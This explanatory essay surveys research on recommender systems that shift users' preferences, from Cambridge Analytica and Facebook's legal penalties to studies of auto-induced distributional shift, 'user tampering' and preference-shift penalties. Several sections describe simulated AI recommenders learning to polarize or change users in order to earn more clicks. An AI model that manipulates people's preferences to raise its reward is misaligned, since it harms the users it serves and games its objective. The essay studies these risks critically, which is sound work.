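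None of these studies measured the effect of Cambridge Analytica's adverts. That would have required the firm to withhold the adverts from a random group of voters and later compare them with voters who were shown the adverts, much as Facebook did with its voting message in 2010. No investigator has reported finding such a comparison.

The firm's purpose is much easier to establish. It signed a contract to buy profiles of voters, and its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted of changing their minds. Setting out to change voters' minds counts as purpose on the Model Penal Code's scale. The boasts are good evidence of what the company wanted to do, but they are poor evidence that it succeeded, because they were sales talk and it had reason to exaggerate. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, Cambridge Analytica was at least attempting manipulation, because it planned to exploit traits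 that voters didn't know it had inferred.

### What the courts decided about Facebook

The largest penalties have concerned what Facebook told its users. In July 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 order by misleading people about how much control they had over their data, including data that their friends' apps could collect. The settlement also required Facebook to set up a privacy committee on its board and Mark Zuckerberg to personally certify its compliance at regular intervals. In Britain, Facebook paid the ICO £500,000. SCL Elections was fined £18,000 for ignoring an enforcement notice, and Nix is barred from running a company for seven years.

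New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021, and the case went to trial in September 2026. The state's child safety case against Meta was separate. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, jurors found 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives willfully deceptive. Nine of the 26 concerned the company's response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, such as its promises to investigate suspicious apps. The others covered users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech and whether Facebook enforced its rules equally, according to Hendricks (2026) in *Potential $219 billion penalty*. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reported that the jury rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, including misinformation about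 COVID-19.

The jury based its total of 43,899,720 violations on estimates of how many people the statements could have reached. For each of 11 statements in major news outlets, it counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the population of New Mexico. For each of 15 statements through the company's own channels, it counted 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users in 2020. The jury did not need to decide whether Cambridge Analytica had manipulated voters, and it did not do so.

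On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. He found that Facebook had known it couldn't carry out the thorough investigation it promised, and he called the one it did carry out "willfully ineffective" (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). Facebook had said it would tell users when apps misused their data, but it told them about two apps out of thousands (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Meta plans to appeal. Its lawyer argued that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them.

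## Learning algorithms that change their own users

Unlike Cambridge Analytica, a recommender can influence people's tastes without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning algorithm will start to exploit that influence. Its main example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by learning users' tastes better or by changing those tastes so that clicks are easier to predict.

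Making users easier to predict is a form of auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), since the recommender changes its own future data. Most machine learning methods assume that each new example comes from the same fixed source whatever the algorithm does. ADS can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions works and so encounters fewer of them. But the designers of a news recommender wanted to predict their existing readers better without changing them.

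### Who uses the service and what they like

Suppose a news site has 1,000 readers who each click on one article a day. Its recommender correctly predicts 90% of the clicks of 500 football fans and 50% of the clicks of 500 readers with varied tastes, so its overall accuracy is 70%. A better model might correctly predict 60% of the varied readers' clicks, which would raise overall accuracy to 75%. If half of the varied readers left the site instead, accuracy would rise to (450 + 125)/750, or about 77%, without any improvement in the model. If those 250 readers stayed and became football fans, it would rise to 80%.

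Suppose x is the reader and y is what the reader clicks on. When readers leave, the mix of people who use the service changes, so P(x) changes, which is called covariate shift. When a given reader comes to like different things, P(y|x) changes, which is called concept shift.

Krueger and colleagues give plausible causes for both covariate shift, a change in who uses a site, and concept shift, a change in what its users prefer. Covariate shift may occur when an outlet publishes inflammatory articles that attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. Concept shift may occur because people tend to find a false story more credible once they have seen it before (psychologists call this the illusory truth effect), which may make them more interested in similar stories. A site's readership can therefore become more extreme through covariate shift alone, without any reader's preferences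 changing.

### When an algorithm acts on an incentive

The researchers use three terms to separate having an incentive from acting on it:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the algorithm's score.
- It is revealed if the algorithm would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the algorithm actually behaves that way.

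The news site's recommender has an incentive to drive away readers with varied interests, because they are harder to predict. Engineers can usually hide this incentive from the recommender by making it myopic, so that it optimizes only the immediate reward. Even a recommender that isn't myopic might not pursue the incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles make people leave.

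Real systems are hard to judge because a recommender that does not change its users may just be badly trained. The researchers therefore built two tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. They called these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In one of the unit tests, a single learner plays this game against its own previous move.

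| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did in the previous round, defecting now earns it 1/2 more than cooperating. But defecting also lowers the next round's reward by 1, so each defection reduces its total reward by 1/2. The learner averages 0 per round if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects.

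The researchers trained the learner with a weight of zero on all future rewards, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it fails the test, because it is pursuing a long-run incentive that its training was supposed to hide. Cooperation here represents giving up a click today to make a reader more predictable tomorrow.

### Paying for an easier task

The other unit test is a prediction problem. In every round the learner guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is always zero. The variance of y₂ is 1, and the variance of y₁ is normally σ². But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for y₂, y₁ is exactly zero in the next round and therefore perfectly predictable.

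A guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on y₂ from 1 to about 1.25, but reduces the expected error on y₁ in the next round by σ². If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses zero has a total expected error of 2 a round, while one that always guesses slightly above 0.5 for y₂ has an error of about 1.25. The second learner predicts y₂ less accurately in order to make its task easier, and a learner fails the test to the extent that it adopts this strategy.

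### Copying the best performers

Ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) that trains many learners in parallel and regularly compares them. In the version they used, copies of learners from the top 20% replace the worst-performing 20%, and the method then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Population-based training is an outer loop around the ordinary training, which is the inner loop.

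With the outer loop, learners often failed both tests, and more often in larger populations and when copying was more frequent. The measure of success hadn't changed, since the outer loop ranked learners by their reward or loss in a single round.

Selecting on one round's reward favours cooperation because learners that cooperate more earn more on average. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability p earns an average of (p − 1)/2 a round. The inner loop still favours defection, because it treats the previous move as fixed, and defecting then always gives a higher reward. The outer loop compares whole learners, so it is more likely to replace a steady defector, which earns −1/2 a round, than a steady cooperator, which earns 0. In effect, this selection relies on a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too.

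An outer loop can also reveal the incentive by maximizing total reward over several rounds. When the researchers used such a loop in place of population-based training, learners again cooperated, but they didn't when the interval was only one round.

Q-learning failed even without an outer loop. As used here, it records the average reward each move has earned and usually picks the move with the higher average. In three of the five runs shown in the main text, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A single defection after repeated cooperation earns 1/2, which raises the average for defecting. If the learner keeps defecting, it earns −1/2 each time, which lowers that average again, so it goes back to cooperating.

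Q-learning failed in 10 of the 30 runs, and only when the researchers set the initial state to cooperation and gave the learner an artificial memory of a defection that had earned −1/2. Without this contrived start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a zero weight on the future doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is weak evidence that Q-learning often fails.

### A simulated news site

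Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on something. Readers of that type then become more or less loyal to the site, depending on how much they like the top article, and their interest in that article's topic always grows a little.

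The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which here only copied the most accurate recommenders without changing their settings. Accuracy rose faster with copying, but the user base and readers' interests also shifted faster, and interests shifted further overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of reader.

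A recommender might change its readers more just because it is more accurate, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with copying caused more shift than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Apparently only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit their influence.

The simulation can't show how easily real readers change, because the researchers programmed every recommendation to make readers like its topic more. Even the ordinary recommender therefore shifts their interests. The results also depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each type of reader and on the audience changing faster than individual tastes. The researchers call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". It does show that, where recommendations can influence readers, the training method can affect how much a recommender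 uses that influence.

### Moving learners between environments

To hide the incentive again, the researchers tried context swapping. They gave each learner its own copy of the environment and moved every learner to a different copy after each round. With swapping, the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. Since population-based training ranks learners against each other, helping a rival makes a learner less likely to be copied.

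Context swapping reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped every Q-learning failure.

Swapping recommenders between copies of the simulated news site did not work, and readers shifted about as fast and as far as before. The copies start with the same readers but drift apart. If one fills up with football fans and another with people who read about politics, a recommender that moves between them has to keep relearning what to recommend. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made the recommenders learn less well. Other researchers have tried penalizing preference shifts directly, in simulations of recommenders that plan further ahead.

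### The same metric with a different training method

Suppose an engineer adds population-based training to a click predictor because tuning it by hand is slow. The new version may start to pursue changes in its users, although the metric is still accuracy and nobody wanted the users to change. A colleague who compared the old and new objectives or read the engineer's emails would find no sign of this.

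It is hard to find anyone here who intended the change. The copying step doesn't foresee anything, so it fails Ashton's test of intent. The case of the trained recommender is less clear, because an observer could describe it as giving up accuracy now for readers who are easier to predict later, which roughly fits the functional definition of intent. The engineer may be negligent if a competent one would have checked for such effects, which has been easier to argue since the risk was described in print in 2020.

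Companies use outer loops on live recommenders. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes AI agents that propose settings for a recommender in production, test them on real users, and use the best past settings to decide what to try next. The new settings improved the company's main metrics at three stages of the ranking process. The published tests cover engagement and diversity, but not whether users' tastes changed.

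This loop has less control than population-based training, because it selects settings but does not copy whole trained models. Whether it could reward changes in users probably depends on how long each test lasts. Users' tastes have little time to change in an afternoon, but if the same people kept the same settings for three months, the loop would select settings that gradually made them click more.

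### Evidence from real platforms

The best evidence that an algorithm can change who uses a service comes from India. Kalra (2025, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*) replaced the personalized feed of 2 million users of a TikTok-like platform with random posts for a month, while 6 million others kept the usual algorithm. Time on the platform fell by 35%, and users saw 27% fewer toxic posts (defined here as posts attacking India's Muslim minority). The people who had seen the most toxic posts before the change cut their use the most, and survey answers suggest that they moved to other apps. The algorithm had evidently helped keep them on the platform, so changing it produced a covariate shift.

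Kalra found little sign of a concept shift. A survey of more than 8,000 users showed no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points. People with random feeds were also 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, which suggests that their tastes stayed the same while they were shown fewer toxic posts. But a month without personalization can't reverse or reveal changes that years of personalization may already have caused.

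YouTube's recommender seems to have been less partisan than its users. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared bots that copied real people's viewing with bots that switched to following the recommendations. The recommendations led to more moderate videos, especially for the most partisan users. This counts against the idea that the algorithm was pushing those users toward the extremes. Because the recommendations were followed by bots, the study could not test whether they change people's tastes.

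*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a feedback loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in 2022, the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. The boost applied only between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. and ended for each user after one such video appeared. Late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with a randomly chosen control group and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

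Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had underestimated how much some people already liked celebrity videos, and corrected itself when they watched the reminders. Consistent with this, live streams, which a different system supplies, gained no viewers, and the recommendations shifted towards categories popular with fans of celebrity videos. But the share of games in the feed rose by 3.9% after the campaign and that of celebrity videos by only 0.6%, which is slightly hard to reconcile with their explanation. People also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category, which could be due to better matching or to a change in the people themselves.

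A similar loop may exist between chatbots and their users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a chatbot that learns its users' beliefs and repeats them back. The users treat its answers as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. In the model, everyone ends up with a false belief if the number of users, multiplied by the chatbot's trust in them and by their trust in it, exceeds 1. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 on each side (where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself), the product is 4, so everyone ends up with a false belief. With trust of 0.05 on each side, it is 0.25, and everyone converges on the truth.

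Qiu and colleagues looked at real conversations and found that the range of concepts in people's messages dropped after new GPT versions were released, though in some cases it increased over time. A new version may also attract different users or tasks, so the drop doesn't by itself show that anyone's beliefs changed.

Detecting the effect from the unit tests in a deployed system would require comparing two training methods that share a metric, and none of these studies does that. A company would have to train one recommender with an outer loop and another without, randomly assign users to them for several months, count those users' clicks, and ask them about their tastes. Outsiders can do only part of this. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used a browser extension that rearranged search results to measure how far a search engine can steer clicks, but an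 extension can't change how the company trains its ranker.

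## Simulated recommenders that shift preferences to raise engagement

Krueger and colleagues studied learners whose training was supposed to stop them from planning ahead, but some newer recommenders plan ahead by design. Their developers use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn the largest total reward over a series of actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, note that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use this method.

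A recommender that plans ahead can get more clicks by changing its user's preferences. For example, a left-leaning reader might click on 30% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. If the recommender always shows left-wing articles, it gets 9 clicks on average from 30 recommendations. But suppose each right-wing article annoys the reader and makes them a fifth more likely to click on left-wing articles afterwards. Five right-wing articles would then raise the 30% to about 75% (0.3 × 1.2⁵). A recommender that showed those five first would average half a click from them and almost 19 from the 25 left-wing articles that followed, more than twice as many clicks in total.

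A myopic recommender would not do this deliberately, because a right-wing article always has a lower expected immediate reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for cases where a recommender learns to change a user's opinions because the change leads to more reward later.

### Opinions on the path to reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans analyse the problem with a causal influence diagram, in which squares stand for a system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. An arrow means that one thing affects another. In the simplest diagram of a recommender, the recommendation affects the user's recorded clicks, which determine the reward.

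To show what this leaves out, they imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform. Both have clicked on the same three recommended articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click if it now suggests an article on federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle for the user's hidden interests and opinions. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to that circle, because what people read can change what they care about.

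This creates a second path to reward, from a recommendation through the user's opinions to later clicks. When a circle lies on a path from a decision to a reward, the system has an instrumental control incentive on it, meaning that the system could affect its reward by affecting what the circle represents. The path alone doesn't show that changing opinions would increase the reward. If it would, user tampering is "learnable". A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences.

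This second definition distinguishes changing readers as a means from changing them as a side effect. The click-trained feed from the first section changes its readers only as a side effect, so it isn't tampering. The recommender that opens with five right-wing articles does count as tampering, because those articles raise engagement only by making the reader more partisan.

Researchers had already proposed fixes for a related problem called reward tampering, in which a system alters how its own score is calculated. Most of these fixes don't work for recommenders, because the scoring rule, such as one point per click, stays the same while the user changes. Several also assume that the hidden quantity at risk doesn't affect what the system observes next. But a user's opinions affect their clicks, and a recommender that couldn't observe clicks would have nothing to learn from.

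Engineers might, in principle, fix this problem by modeling a user's initial preferences and rewarding the recommender for the engagement that this model predicts, rather than for actual clicks. But if the user later became interested in politics on their own, the recommender would keep recommending content that suited their old tastes.

### Thirty recommendations to a simulated user

To test whether a recommender would exploit the incentive, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a platform with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user receives 30 recommendations, and the recommender earns one point per click. Future points lose 0.1% of their value per step, so a click on the last recommendation is worth about 97% as much as a click on the first.

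The simulation has five kinds of user. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. The "moderate left" user starts with a 30% chance for left-wing posts, 25% for centrist ones and 10% for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the rest. When a left-wing or right-wing user gets a post from the other side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the chance at 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

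The recommender has no access to these probabilities; its only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. It was trained with a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best possible strategy. Deep Q-learning, the version companies use, might have settled on a harmless strategy even if a more rewarding one existed.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender typically went through three phases:

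1. In roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts and learned from the clicks what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts to users who had by then become more likely to click on them.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists what they already liked, because nothing in the simulation could polarize them. The same three phases appeared with users it had not been trained on, and retraining it produced much the same strategy every time.

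A much simpler recommender got about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because it means the learner settled on tampering when a safer strategy would have done about as well. However, ten random posts include about three from the other side, and in this simulation those polarize the user too. Some of the simple recommender's clicks probably came from this accidental polarization, so its score overstates how many clicks a harmless recommender could get.

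Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation shows that a standard learning method can find and use a polarizing effect from clicks alone. It isn't evidence that opposing views polarize real people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed that effect into the simulation.

An operator could also explicitly train a recommender to polarize users. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, including one agent meant to polarize users and another meant to depolarize them. Anyone who read those reward functions could see the aim, whereas the reward in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation counts only clicks.

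### Predicting a shift before launch

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed that before launching a new recommender, companies estimate how it would change its users' preferences and train it to change them less.

They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector (a list of numbers), uₜ, and the item the user chooses as another vector, xₜ. Engagement is the product of the two, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

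engagement = uₜ · xₜ

In the simulation, both vectors have length 1 and lie on a circle, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the item points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at right angles to them, and −1 if it points the opposite way.

A company has records of what people saw and chose, but not of their preferences. The method infers the preferences and projects them forward:

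1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates their next preferences. A formula that the researchers assume to be correct turns this estimate into a prediction of what the user will choose. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real choices.
2. The proposed recommender then picks items for a simulated user, and the network predicts a choice. The program adds both to the user's history.
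3. The program repeats the second step as far into the future as required and averages over many simulated users.

People's tastes also change without a recommender, so the forecast needs a baseline. The ideal baseline is how someone's preferences would develop if they could see and take in everything available. Nobody has data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks items at random and call the changes under it natural preference shifts.

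Their measure of distance compares how much people like the items they choose with how much they would have liked the same items if their preferences had changed only in a way the designers trust:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here E is the expected value, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is either the user's initial preferences or their natural ones. For example, if a recommender has moved a user's preferences to 270° on the circle and the user chooses an item at 270°, engagement is 1. If a random feed would have left the user's preferences at 80°, the same item would have scored cos 190°, or about −0.98, under those preferences. This step therefore adds 1.98 to the distance, close to the maximum of 2.

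The formula can also miss a large change. If someone's preference moves from 130° to 250° and they choose an item at 190°, halfway between, the item scores 0.5 under both preferences, so the formula gives a distance of zero. Carroll and colleagues say other measures could replace theirs.

The penalized objective is engagement minus a share of each distance. If both shares are a third, the objective equals a third of the sum of three scores, which rate the chosen items by the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three scores equally, so their penalized recommender in effect maximizes this sum.

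### What the penalty changed

They trained four recommenders, two myopic and two with a long horizon, and ran each 1,000 times. For the results below, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, without the neural network's estimates.

| Engagement, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
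| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender gets the most engagement, at 7.49. But with their original preferences, users would have been indifferent to what it led them to choose (−0.08), and with the preferences they would have developed from a random feed, they would have disliked it (−1.09). Its summed score, 6.33, is the lowest of the four recommenders.

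The ordinary myopic recommender also shifted its users' preferences. Its distance from their initial preferences is 3.72 (5.71 − 1.99), about half the long-horizon recommender's 7.57. A system that doesn't plan ahead can still shift preferences by repeatedly showing users whatever suits them best at the time.

With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's summed score rises to 16.05. The penalty trained the recommender to maximize this same sum, so plots of the users' preferences are better evidence. They show that preferences stayed closer to where they started and to where a random feed would have taken them.

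Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. The penalized recommender gets 8% less engagement than the ordinary myopic recommender, but 30% less than the unpenalized long-horizon one, which is the system a company would be giving up.

The penalized recommender also served users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so its "distance" from the initial preferences is negative. A person whose tastes had matured might find its recommendations outdated.

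A real company would have to rely on the neural network's estimates. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon recommenders on behaviour simulated by the network, the penalized recommender still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalized one. But the network estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Its estimates ranked the two correctly but made the worse one look much safer than it was, which matters if a company plans to launch any recommender that scores above some threshold.

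### How natural is a random feed?

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that a recommender that plans ahead would gain by changing users' preferences. Preferences are points on a circle, and users start around 130°. Preferences tend to drift towards two attractor points, 80° and 270°. Users' choices become more predictable near these points, especially 270°, which raises engagement because users more reliably choose what suits them. A random feed mostly led users to 80°, while the unpenalized long-horizon recommender drove them to 270°. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real settings may not reward manipulation in this way, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

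The random feed is a questionable baseline for how people would behave without a recommender. Simulated users have to choose something at every step, but real people can leave. The Indian users in Kalra's experiment spent much less time on the platform once their feed was random. *To Recommend or Not?* (2022) identifies the lack of a credible baseline without recommenders as a general obstacle to measuring their effects.

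Natural shifts in preferences are also not always good. Someone drifting into an eating disorder might be glad of a recommender that changed their course, but this method would penalize the recommender for doing so.

### Which preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines how to decide which preferences an AI system should satisfy when it can change the preferences by which people judge it. Engineers usually train AI systems as if users' preferences, represented as a reward function, were fixed.

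In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The first one is worth −100 by Bob's original preferences, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. Suppose the system maximizes his total satisfaction, scoring each step by his preferences at the time. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so the system will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The original Bob would have wanted it never to show him such material, while the converted Bob wants it always to do so, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

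The numbers don't show whether Bob is right before or after his preferences about conspiracy theories change. They could be the same for a child who hated piano lessons at first and came to love them, and many parents would approve of that change.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count.

| Whose judgment counts | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment (real-time reward) | It can pay to turn people into someone easier to please, as with Bob |
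| The person at the end (final reward) | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| The person at the start (initial reward) | Early views get locked in, and the person may end up miserable |
| The person they would have become without the system (natural shifts) | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, provided the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged (constrained real-time reward) | Often the system may do nothing at all |
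| The person now, about the next step only (myopic reward) | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| An ideal version of the person, chosen in advance (privileged reward) | Somebody has to choose the ideal, and pursuing it can still lead people away from it |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing (ParetoUD) | If the versions disagree enough, the system may do nothing at all |

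Judging a system by a user's initial preferences can be unsafe, even though fixed preferences seem to give the system no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. By his initial preferences, his AI assistant should motivate him. Once he is a poet, however, he hates the life, and by his new preferences every further step is worth −10. The assistant would keep encouraging him because it is still judged by his initial preferences.

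Natural shifts, the 2022 baseline, are now one flawed option among eight. The earlier penalized objective added three of these options together, which limits the damage if one is badly wrong but doesn't show that any of them is right.

Shortening the system's horizon is also only a partial solution. It rules out manipulation that takes many steps, or whose initial losses can't be recovered in the time available. Under some simplifying conditions, Carroll and colleagues prove that if the changed person would yield a higher average reward than the system could ever get from the unchanged one, changing them increases total reward once the horizon is long enough. For example, if converting a reader loses 100 clicks at first and then brings one extra click a day, the system recovers the loss after 100 days. But a short horizon also keeps the system from accounting for long-term harms, such as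 the trust that clickbait loses over time. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight answers they consider either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Language models raise the same difficulty, since people usually rate a response after it has had a chance to influence them. The argument mainly rules out a single formula that works everywhere. Teachers and doctors also change what people want without a theory of whose preferences count, and Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

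### Looking for shifts in real data

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that no one had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu and colleagues (2022) came closer to real behaviour by testing recommenders on simulated users whose responses they modelled on real logs.

They define a person's initial preference for an item as the chance that the person clicks on it when it appears alone. They then track the click rate and the proportion of clicks that go to the person's initial favourites. Their manipulation score rises when a ranking gets more clicks than one based on initial preferences, but a smaller proportion of those clicks go to the initial favourites.

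In one synthetic example, a user chooses among three ways to travel. The user's favourite is fast but expensive, the second is slow and cheap, and the third is a decoy that is slower and more expensive than the second. Putting the second option and its decoy at the top makes the second look like a bargain. The click rate rises only from 25.6% to 26.4%, but the favourite's share of clicks falls from 50% to 24%.

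In a simulation using a model of users trained on search logs, ranking by initial preference gave a click rate of 19.6%, and 84% of clicks went to favourites. Ranking to maximize clicks raised the click rate to 23.2% and cut the favourites' share to 55%. A second model, based on logs from NetEase Games, covered several rounds of recommendations. Zhu and colleagues used it to measure how much people's ranked lists of favourites changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different lists). The score was 0.77 under a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks and 0.65 under one that ranked by initial preferences. Most of the change would therefore have happened without the pursuit of clicks, which accounts for only about 0.12 of the score.

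Zhu and colleagues conclude that recommenders can manipulate real users, but their evidence does not establish this. The users in their study were simulated by models fitted to logs. Also, a user may click on something other than a favourite because it is a pleasant discovery, or just out of a habit of clicking near the top of a list.

Ordinary ranking models were more manipulative when trained on logs from a manipulative recommender. An engineer who trains a simple click predictor on old logs may therefore reproduce a previous system's manipulation without wanting to or noticing.

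*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, by Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook, sets out a theory of how people's interests narrow towards what a recommender shows them. The researchers note that this narrowing can increase engagement and also lead to echo chambers.

Some later work gives users a more active role. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who adjust to a recommender on a social network, and finds conditions under which its recommendations eventually stop affecting their opinions directly. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what it would take for users to train the algorithm instead. In this model, people decide deliberately whether to start something but impulsively how long to continue.

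Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but finds a favourite singer hard to switch off. If the singer keeps them listening for 60 minutes and calm music for 30, they have to turn the singer down more than half the time before calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now, so only people who look far enough ahead will do it. The others end up serving the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that users can steer the algorithm much more easily if they can signal disinterest with a little effort, such as an extra click. This result is theoretical and assumes that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves.

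The bedtime-video experiment by Luo and colleagues randomly assigned real users, but it measured engagement rather than preferences. The researchers recommend that platforms judge campaigns by their long-term effects on the whole system, and suggest that platforms could also use such campaigns to discover tastes users already have.

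## The experiment on X's feed algorithm

The best evidence that a feed algorithm can change real people's political views comes from an experiment on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not change their views.

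### Switching the algorithm on and off

X gave its users two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. On the "For you" tab, an algorithm added posts from other accounts, moved some posts up and left others out. Anyone could switch between the tabs, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. They recruited active users through the polling company YouGov and paid them $2.50 to stay on the feed they were assigned and answer a second survey. About 85% said they had mostly or always complied.

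Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers assigned people to the two feeds with equal probability, regardless of which they had used before, so about half had to switch. The researchers estimated the effect of turning the algorithm on from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off from the other 3,759.

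| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The first row is an average score for how highly people ranked issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows show percentages of people. The investigations are the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and Volodymyr Zelensky is Ukraine's president. Turning the algorithm on raised the three figures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points (rounding makes two of the gaps in the table look slightly larger). Because the assignment was random, these increases estimate how much the algorithm shifted people's preferences compared with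 a chronological feed.

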